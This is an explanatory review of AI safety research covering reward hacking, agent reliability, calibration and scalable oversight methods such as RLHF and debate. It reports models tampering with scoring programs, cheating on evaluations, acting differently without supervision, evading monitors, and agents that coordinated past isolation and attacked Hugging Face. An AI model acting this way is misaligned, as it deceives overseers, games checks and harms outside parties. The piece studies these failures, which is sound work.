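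Further training a language model on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make it misbehave much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this problem with goal misgeneralization. In both, the model learns something more general than the developer meant to teach. But the narrow training data often contains bad behaviour, whereas nothing was wrong with any single level of CoinRun.

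### Language-model agents under changed conditions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models had tools and two sets of tasks: 165 from GAIA, which involves web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and then again under changed ones.

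Most models stayed close to their original accuracy in two tests of technical changes. In one, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%. In the other, they renamed parameters and changed the format of dates and data. Many models did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions, although the newest ones were somewhat less sensitive to this. Success on one kind of change is therefore poor evidence about how a model will handle another.

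The models also varied when nothing had changed. If p is the share of runs in which a model completes a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²,

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five. Suppose one agent always completes 80% of its tasks and never completes the rest, while another completes every task four times in five. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.36. People can learn which jobs not to give the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Differences between identical runs aren't distributional shift, though they matter for error incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from such variation. They also mean that passing a test once is weak evidence that an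 agent will pass it again, let alone in a new setting.

Models now perform better on new data than they did in 2016. The speech recogniser of 2016 failed on speech with background noise, while these agents mostly keep working when tools fail or data formats change. But nobody has a general method for making a model robust to a shift its developers did not foresee. The technical changes in these tests were also fairly mild, and Rabanser's group tried only one way of connecting the models to their tools for each set of tasks.

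### Do language models recognise their own failures?

After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it how confident it was that it had succeeded. They distinguished calibration from discrimination. A calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, and a model with good discrimination reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. A model that completes 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check.

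Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which an overseer with limited time needs most, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

Other tests from 2026 had similarly uneven results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. Two models did better than the human tester, but a comparison with one person doesn't show that they judge their own answers better than people generally do.

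Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This is bad for safety because unfamiliar tasks tend to be harder, so a model is likely to be most overconfident when people most need a warning. An average over easy and hard questions could hide the problem because the two errors partly cancel.

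Unsolved mathematics is about as far from a model's training data as a question can be, since nobody has written down the answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. The researchers excluded 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that for a random pair of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, it had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time.

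That is clearly better than guessing, on questions much harder than telling digits from noise. It still falls well short of the system Amodei and colleagues wanted, one that could be left to judge when it needed help. A mathematician could use such estimates to decide which conjectures the model should try first, but would still have to check every proof.

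## Did reward hacking appear outside toy problems?

In 2016 most known examples of reward hacking came from games, simulations and small experiments, although Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common. By 2025 advanced language models were cheating on programming tests, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

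### Where bad rewards come from

*Concrete Problems* names six sources of reward hacking. One is that an agent can observe only part of what its designer cares about, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can simply close its eyes. In theory, there is always a reward based on the robot's observations and actions that matches the true goal, but it might depend on everything the robot had seen and done for hours, which would make it impractical.

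Complicated systems also offer more loopholes, just as longer programs contain more bugs. In Super Mario, for example, a player can make the game run arbitrary code just by playing it in a certain way. When a reward refers to an abstract concept such as tidiness, a neural network has to learn the concept from examples, and it may give very high scores to strange inputs that nobody would call tidy.

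Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. Suppose an hour of cleaning takes a tenth of a litre and leaves ten desks clean. If robots have so far used bleach only to clean, the amount they use has been a perfect measure of their work. But a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour 50 litres down the drain in that hour, clean nothing, and earn 500 times the reward.

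This is why a flawed reward can work well for years and then fail when a better agent comes along. Suppose one in a thousand possible strategies is a hack, and every hack scores higher than any honest strategy. If training tries n strategies at random and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps a hack is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

If one in 1,000 strategies exploits a flaw in the reward, a search that tries 100 strategies at random has about a 10% chance of finding such an exploit. The chance rises to 63% for 1,000 strategies and over 99.99% for 10,000. The reward is equally bad in all three cases, but the smallest search will usually miss the flaw.

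Feedback loops are a special case of Goodhart's law, as when advertising software enlarges whichever ads get clicks. The last source of reward hacking is that something in the agent's own environment has to compute the reward. A program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts its points. Amodei and colleagues thought such tampering would be particularly hard to prevent, because every design needs a physical device to do the counting.

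### The boat that didn't finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

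Google DeepMind (2020) explained the failure as badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to its goal. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In that case the designer assigns every position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is 1 or slightly less. With γ = 1, a boat that goes in a circle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. This would have fixed the boat race, but it requires a reliable measure of progress. A race track has one, and most office work doesn't.

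OpenAI also proposed more general remedies. The agent could learn from recordings of human players, get feedback from people, or train on many games and infer that players of racing games usually want to finish.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built several of these failures into small test worlds. Each world rewards the agent using a reward function and scores it using a hidden performance function, which measures what the designer wants. If the two functions are the same, the world poses a robustness problem, and the agent only has to earn its reward under difficult conditions. If they differ, it poses a specification problem, and an agent can earn a high reward while performing badly.

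"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a boat race that simplifies CoastRunners. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and loses 1 point per step. Going back and forth over one arrow tile earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, the same rate as sailing around the track. In another environment, the agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is there.

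Leike's group trained two RL agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both agents learned to go back and forth in the boat race, put on the bucket, and take the short path when the supervisor was away. They earned high rewards but scored poorly on the hidden performance measure. They also had trouble with the robustness problems. In a world where the crossing over a lava lake moved by one square after training, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points, often because they walked straight into the lava or kept bumping into a wall.

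The specification problems may seem unfair, because nothing tells the agent that the bucket isn't a sprinkler. Leike and colleagues accepted that solving them sounds impossible for an agent that only follows its reward, but they wanted agents to "charitably infer our intentions". A2C had no way to do so because it had no information about tomatoes or buckets. A language model does have that information, so it should have a better chance.

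### The same worlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B on text versions of these worlds. None of these was among the strongest models of 2026. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves, but didn't explain the task or the reward. The table gives the average scores of two of the models.

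| World | GPT-5-mini, reward | GPT-5-mini, hidden performance | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reward | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Boat race | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Tomato watering | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Interruption | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |
| Distributional shift (lava) | −34.12 | Same as reward | −6.54 | Same as reward |

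The gap in Absent Supervisor is more simply explained by models taking the short path across the tile every time than by cheating when the supervisor is away. Çağatan and Zhao found that all four models preferred that path whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent that always crosses the tile loses 30 points in half of the episodes according to the reward, and in all of them according to the hidden measure, which makes an average gap of 15. GPT-5-mini's gap was 14.7. A model that took advantage of the supervisor's absence would have earned more reward, because it would have avoided the penalty when the supervisor was present.

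In the boat race, GPT-5-mini ended up going back and forth between two squares, but this also wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because it earned less reward than the Qwen model that completed laps. Not knowing the task explains part of such failures, since telling the other Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96.

Even a good score could be misleading. In the interruption world, a tile on the way to the goal may shut the agent down, and a safe agent shouldn't disable the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect. After the tile shut it down, the model wrote that the object "must have been picked up".

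On the lava world, all four models scored far below the maximum of about 40, ranging from −54.67 to −6.54. GPT-5-mini found its way around the lava in some episodes but misjudged its own position in others. These models had not trained on the original layout, so their failures reflect weak spatial reasoning more than a failure to adapt to change.

Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments are much better evidence of reward hacking. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all the models scored near the bottom on both reward and hidden performance. Afterwards, the two largest earned a reward of about 22 in the boat race, where the maximum was about 25 (half a point for each of 50 steps). Their hidden performance was near 0 because they had learned to collect reward without going anywhere.

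In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 40 and hidden performance of about 25. It could hardly have earned that reward while incurring the penalty in half of its episodes, so it had probably learned to behave better under supervision. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a reward of about 25 and hidden performance of about 10. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap narrowed in the largest model, although it is about 15 for both models in these rounded figures. They stopped the largest runs before training had fully settled, so the final gap might have been different.

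Training did solve the lava world at every model size. This fits MIRI's argument, which Leike's group also made, that agents have an incentive to correct their mistakes but not their goals. The exception was an island surrounded by water, where most of the trained models learned to walk into the water. An agent loses a point with each step, so one that drowns after 5 steps loses fewer points than one that wanders for 50. Only one run, which used the largest model, produced an agent that reliably reached the goal.

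Çağatan and Zhao tried to fix these failures by rewarding individual steps more precisely, telling the models to explore, showing them more of their own history, and adding randomness, but none of this worked. By their account, a model that is already competent when training starts quickly finds an easy source of reward, training reinforces that behavior, and the model stops trying alternatives.

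### Cheating on programming tests

Developers had already encountered reward hacking in products. They often train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict human judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. A language model can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores for incoherent text. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this problem, called over-optimization, in a 2022 paper.

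*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview published by MIRI, describes another case. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins. The trained models wrote about goblins more often, OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, and the habit spread. The case combines two of the sources of reward hacking identified in 2016, a learned concept and a feedback loop.

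RL on programming tasks relies on automatic tests more than on human judgement. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the non-profit's evaluations of models from several developers on such tasks. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing. On another task, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison with the correct answer succeeded. These are practical examples of the last source in the 2016 list, in which the agent can tamper with a reward that its environment computes.

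METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, and found it more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks. On one research task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thought o3 might have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because those tasks were harder. The true rates may well have been higher, since each of METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs missed some that the other caught.

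METR also pointed out that the CoastRunners agent, unlike o3, had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that it was doing anything wrong. After one of o3's hacks, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. Understanding the designer's intentions, which OpenAI had hoped in 2016 would help, was therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking.

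Instructions hardly helped either. METR ran o3 on one task 20 times with each of five prompts. The model tried to cheat in 16 runs with the original prompt, 16 when told not to cheat, and 19 when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. It tried in 14 runs when told not to reward hack, and also in 14 when told that the program would help research on Alzheimer's disease. With only 20 runs per prompt, a difference of two runs means little. METR admitted that the medical story was contrived, so o3 might behave differently if it believed that something important was at stake.

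METR had people do its tasks for comparison and paid them more for better scores. It knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did. METR called the models' cheating relatively harmless because the models described it openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

According to Rogero, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. If this holds for other models, cheating on a programming test is a safety problem even when the program itself doesn't matter.

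### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face attack

By 2026 cheating had made it difficult to measure what a model could do. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

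A much more serious case came in July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents on the board in the thousands.)

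The agents already had the answers, because they had worked out how to generate the secret codes within hours of setting up the board. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would read the record of their work to check how they had obtained the codes. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scoring program worked, not at stealing answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents wanted to get around, so submitting the codes would have worked.

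The 2016 paper described an agent that finds a flaw in its own reward. In July the agents cooperated on the search, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that maximizes only its own score, although the group's success would plausibly have helped most of its members.

METR's account of the motive is the best available, but it is based on only six days of investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. Rogero, citing a talk by OpenAI staff, writes that OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months, and that the company kept training them after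 it discovered and patched the problem. If so, training may have rewarded the kind of behaviour the agents showed in July.

### Why the problem grew with capability

Random search could find the lagoon in CoastRunners, but only an agent that can program could change how a scoring program compares numbers. Better models also get more tools and harder tasks, which give them more opportunities to cheat.

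Better models don't necessarily cheat more often. Suppose an agent tends to choose whichever approach is more likely to get a passing score. If an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a hack 30%, it will work honestly. If the task is harder, so that honest work succeeds only 10% of the time and the hack still succeeds 30%, it will cheat. On the impossible ExploitGym tasks, honest work could not succeed. A better model is more likely to succeed with either approach, so whether it cheats more depends on which chance rises faster and on how hard the tasks are.

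This may explain why the evidence on how often models cheat is mixed. Rogero cites two comparisons in which more capable models generally cheated more, though one developer's models were an exception in each. In another comparison he cites, more capable models cheated less. He finds clearer evidence that the hacks have become more sophisticated. He also cites a benchmark in which some models that didn't cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

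### Which of the 2016 remedies did developers try?

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten remedies, and developers have tried several of them in some form. Careful engineering has probably helped most. Rogero reports general agreement that models cheat less when their tests are harder to exploit. But when Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked some ways of finding answers on the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried other commands. After the July attack, researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

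Another suggestion was to keep the agent from understanding how its reward works. METR's figures for o3 are consistent with this helping, since cheating was much rarer where the model couldn't see the whole scoring program. In July, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were uncertain about the scoring program, which shows that a capable agent can try to resolve such uncertainty.

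Amodei and colleagues pointed out limits to two of the other remedies. Capping the reward doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes. o3 sometimes cheated even on tasks where the highest possible score was 1. Training a reward model in advance and then freezing it keeps the agent from influencing it directly, but the agent can still exploit any mistakes in it.

They also proposed having one part of a system check another. Developers now use language models to read other models' reasoning and report cheating, which works fairly well for detection. Using those reports to penalize models in training is riskier. METR warned that a model may learn to cheat in ways the monitoring model can't detect, and cited OpenAI experiments in which this happened. It suggested fixing the scoring program whenever the monitor finds a hack. METR also would not necessarily be reassured if the successors to GPT-5.6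 Sol appeared to cheat less, because they might only have become better at hiding it.

One of the more successful remedies, "inoculation prompting", was not on the 2016 list. Developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still learn to cheat, but it doesn't learn to disobey, and Anthropic found that the wider misbehaviour became less common. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why the technique works, and that other researchers have found gaps in it. The technique also leaves the faulty reward unchanged, so developers still have to find the hack and fix the test.

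## How did scalable oversight become a main line of alignment research?

Scalable oversight became a main line of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, largely because its first successful method also made language models much better products. The method lets a system learn from a fairly small number of human judgements. It works when people can tell good work from bad, but researchers have had much less success with work that people can't judge.

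### Seeing the reward only sometimes

Amodei and colleagues wanted to train a hypothetical cleaning robot on how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result in detail. Suppose each inspection takes three hours and the robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn its job. Inspecting every attempt would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Inspecting a random tenth would take a year and a half.

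*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mainly proposed semi-supervised RL, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes but is scored on all of them. An agent that ignored the other episodes would learn very slowly, so the agent should learn which signals that are easier to get predict the reward, and when to trust them. A cleaning robot might find that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and later that checking for visible dirt works almost as well.

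Amodei and colleagues thought this might also make agents more transparent. If the robot hides a mess under the rug, the user's reaction no longer predicts the real reward, so the robot loses useful, easy-to-get feedback. This argument holds only if a full inspection includes looking under the rug.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a deliberately easy first test, in which an agent learns to balance a pole but sees rewards on only a random 10% of episodes. In a harder version, the agent plays Atari games and chooses which rewards to see, for example by asking how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up. The paper also suggested a hierarchy of agents, in which the top agent rarely receives a reward but sets tasks for the agents below it and rewards them more often.

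### Learning from comparisons

A year later, two of the paper's authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, helped to develop a method that needed no written reward at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the clip that showed better behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time:

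1. The agent acted in its environment and learned to increase the reward that a separate network, the reward model, predicted.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The reward model learned to predict the person's choices.

If r(A) is the total reward the model assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

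Equal rewards give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Elo system in chess similarly turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning.

The reward model learns by minimizing −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice a person made. If it gives A a 73% chance, its loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B, so surprising choices have a larger effect on its rewards. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps predictions at 95%, however much the rewards differ.

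| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but failure to pass the first level of Qbert |
| A simulated robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot running on one leg | 800 | Success |
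| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time, with some confusion when the background changed |

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, far less than the 10% test allowed. Training an Atari agent took about five hours of human work, which Christiano and colleagues priced at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

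Human judgement sometimes worked better than the written reward. In the driving game, the labelers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, which helped the agent learn a skill it would rarely have discovered by chance. But the results with human feedback came from single runs. The researchers also supplied the feedback for the three new behaviours in the table themselves, so the results for those behaviours don't show how well an outsider could teach a skill such as a backflip.

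People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. This counts against the 2016 suggestion to train a reward model in advance and freeze it.

The method required far fewer human judgements, but they were also of a different kind. The 2016 paper had described a few careful inspections that would show when easily obtained signals could be trusted. Christiano's labelers took three to five seconds per comparison, and their quick impressions were the only measure of good behavior. If two offices look equally clean on video, a labeler will rate them equal even if one has a mess under the rug, and the reward model will learn to give them the same reward.

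### From backflips to chat assistants

OpenAI's researchers next applied the method to text, first to summaries and then to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Several of them had worked on the accident agendas, including Christiano and John Schulman, who both co-wrote *Concrete Problems*.

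GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a web page, which is different from doing what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow users' requests. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model on the reward model's scores. This approach became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

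The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

These gains also took little extra computing. The RL step for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, improving an existing model this way was a better investment than training a larger one.

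A contractor can often recognise a helpful answer even though nobody can write a formula for one. A company selling a chat assistant therefore needed the same tool as a researcher trying to avoid badly specified objectives. This is why companies adopted a method meant to reduce the human effort of supervision for their products. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, brought the method to a mass audience.

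InstructGPT also learned from the labelers' habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang's group suspected that the hedging came from its own instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

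The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison, to save money. Ouyang and colleagues stressed that they had trained the model on the preferences of a particular group, whose judgments were influenced by OpenAI's instructions, and did not claim that these were the right preferences to use.

InstructGPT could often follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about code, although its training contained very little of either. This was encouraging for scalable oversight because, if this kind of generalization is reliable, people don't need to supervise every task. However, the researchers showed it only with hand-picked prompts and did not measure how often it worked.

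### Did RLHF help safety?

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He argued that someone had to build the simple version first, and that the engineering would carry over because later proposals for supervising more capable systems also start from a model that learns from an expensive overseer.

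Critics of RLHF argued that it speeds up AI development by making models more profitable, and that it hides problems by training models to look well behaved. Christiano replied to the second objection that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He also thought RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of the failures that matter, such as a model misleading its overseer.

One commenter estimated that ChatGPT alone had had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but was willing to accept it once the commenter explained that total investment, broadly defined, was $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. With little more than intuition to go on, both also guessed how long advanced AI would have been delayed if ChatGPT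 had not been released. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen.

Much of their disagreement was about whether ChatGPT would have done as well if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations, as Christiano thought. About 73% of the time, labelers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline trained only on demonstrations. This is some evidence against him, although labelers' preferences don't measure commercial success. His stronger argument is that somebody would have adopted RLHF soon anyway, because it is useful and not very complicated.

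The objection he found most compelling was about timing. He had expected more ambitious forms of oversight to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by roughly a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. This weakens the case that RLHF had to come early, but the more ambitious methods still needed something like it.

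### When people can't judge the work

All of this assumes that a person can tell which of two results is better. That may be false for a long computer program or a new scientific argument, even if the person has plenty of time.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI agents argue in front of a human judge. Both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing, and each agent is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

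"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where a user should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to know about passports at the start or compare every possible destination. The debate follows one line of argument, because an agent that abandons its line effectively concedes.

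Irving and colleagues explained the potential power of debate using computational complexity. Let H be a judge who can do only quick calculations. If one agent proposes an answer x to question q and the judge checks it, they can solve problems whose solutions are easy to verify, a class called NP. With one reply from an opponent, Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

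That is, she has a statement x that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, a much larger class that contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. The judge can't test a million numbers but can test one. Alice must also say how many primes are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 such steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests, so Alice can't win with a wrong total if Bob plays well.

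The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and said that only experiments could show whether people make good enough judges. In their experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The test favoured debate because the agents could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, whereas a debater using words can make things up.

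*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) offered an alternative, recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people give feedback. According to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided, then use its help to judge a harder task and train a second agent on that, and so on. For example, a person who can't evaluate a large program might first train an assistant to find bugs, because it is easy to check whether a reported bug is real. The assistant could then help the person evaluate programs, and a system trained on those evaluations could help with still larger projects.

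This resembles the hierarchy that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested in 2016, except that weaker agents now help supervise stronger ones. Mistakes can pass from one level to the next. If each of five levels preserves a correct judgement 95% of the time and nobody repairs earlier errors, only 77% of the final judgements will be right.

### Testing oversight before people need it

It is difficult to test whether people can supervise a system more capable than themselves, because the researchers can't check the answers either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but does worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from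 the experts, who only score the result at the end.

Their experiment simplified the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used questions with known answers, so they needed no experts. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and a limit of five minutes per question kept participants from reading the whole story.

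People working with the model beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points on both tasks, and improved on their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. They questioned the model, looked for inconsistencies and used their own judgement, without any special method.

The study was small, with five people on each of two tasks answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best participant on each task because these two did better unaided than the model did, and so didn't fit the design. This was reasonable, but it left eight people. The model was an ordinary assistant that made mistakes but was not deliberately deceptive.

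Early tests of debate were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people to answer questions about a story with limited reading time, and gave them written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make people's answers more accurate, even with a second round of counter-arguments.

Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were language models that could read the story, while the judges could not. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This made the judges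 more accurate, which is consistent with the idea that lies are hard to defend.

Part of this success may come from the debaters telling judges what was in the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this the same year, with weaker models judging stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate did better than having the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where both had the same information. The mixed results matter because people supervising a very capable system may be able to see everything it sees and still not follow its reasoning.

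Using AI to help people criticise work, the basic step in recursive reward modelling, has also partly worked. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with it did so less often than it did alone.

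Joshua Engels and colleagues got less encouraging results in 2025, when they measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They used four games and rated the players' general ability on a scale like chess ratings. When the overseen system was 400 points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10% when looking for hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The games are simplified, but the results suggest that success in debate may not carry over to other kinds of oversight.

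### From limited feedback to possible deception

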